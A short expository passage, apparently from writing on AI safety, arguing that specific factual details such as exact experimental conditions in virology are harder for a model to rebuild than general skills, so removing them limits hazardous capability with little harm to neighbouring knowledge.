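Facts are harder to rebuild than skills. A network can assemble a face detector from edges, curves and textures, but a model can't use general knowledge of a field to work out an arbitrary detail, such as the exact conditions that made one experiment succeed. Someone has to supply that detail or discover it in a laboratory. Removing the details that ordinary virology doesn't need therefore does the least harm to neighbouring skills, and those details are also the hardest part of a hazardous capability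 to rebuild from the skills that remain.
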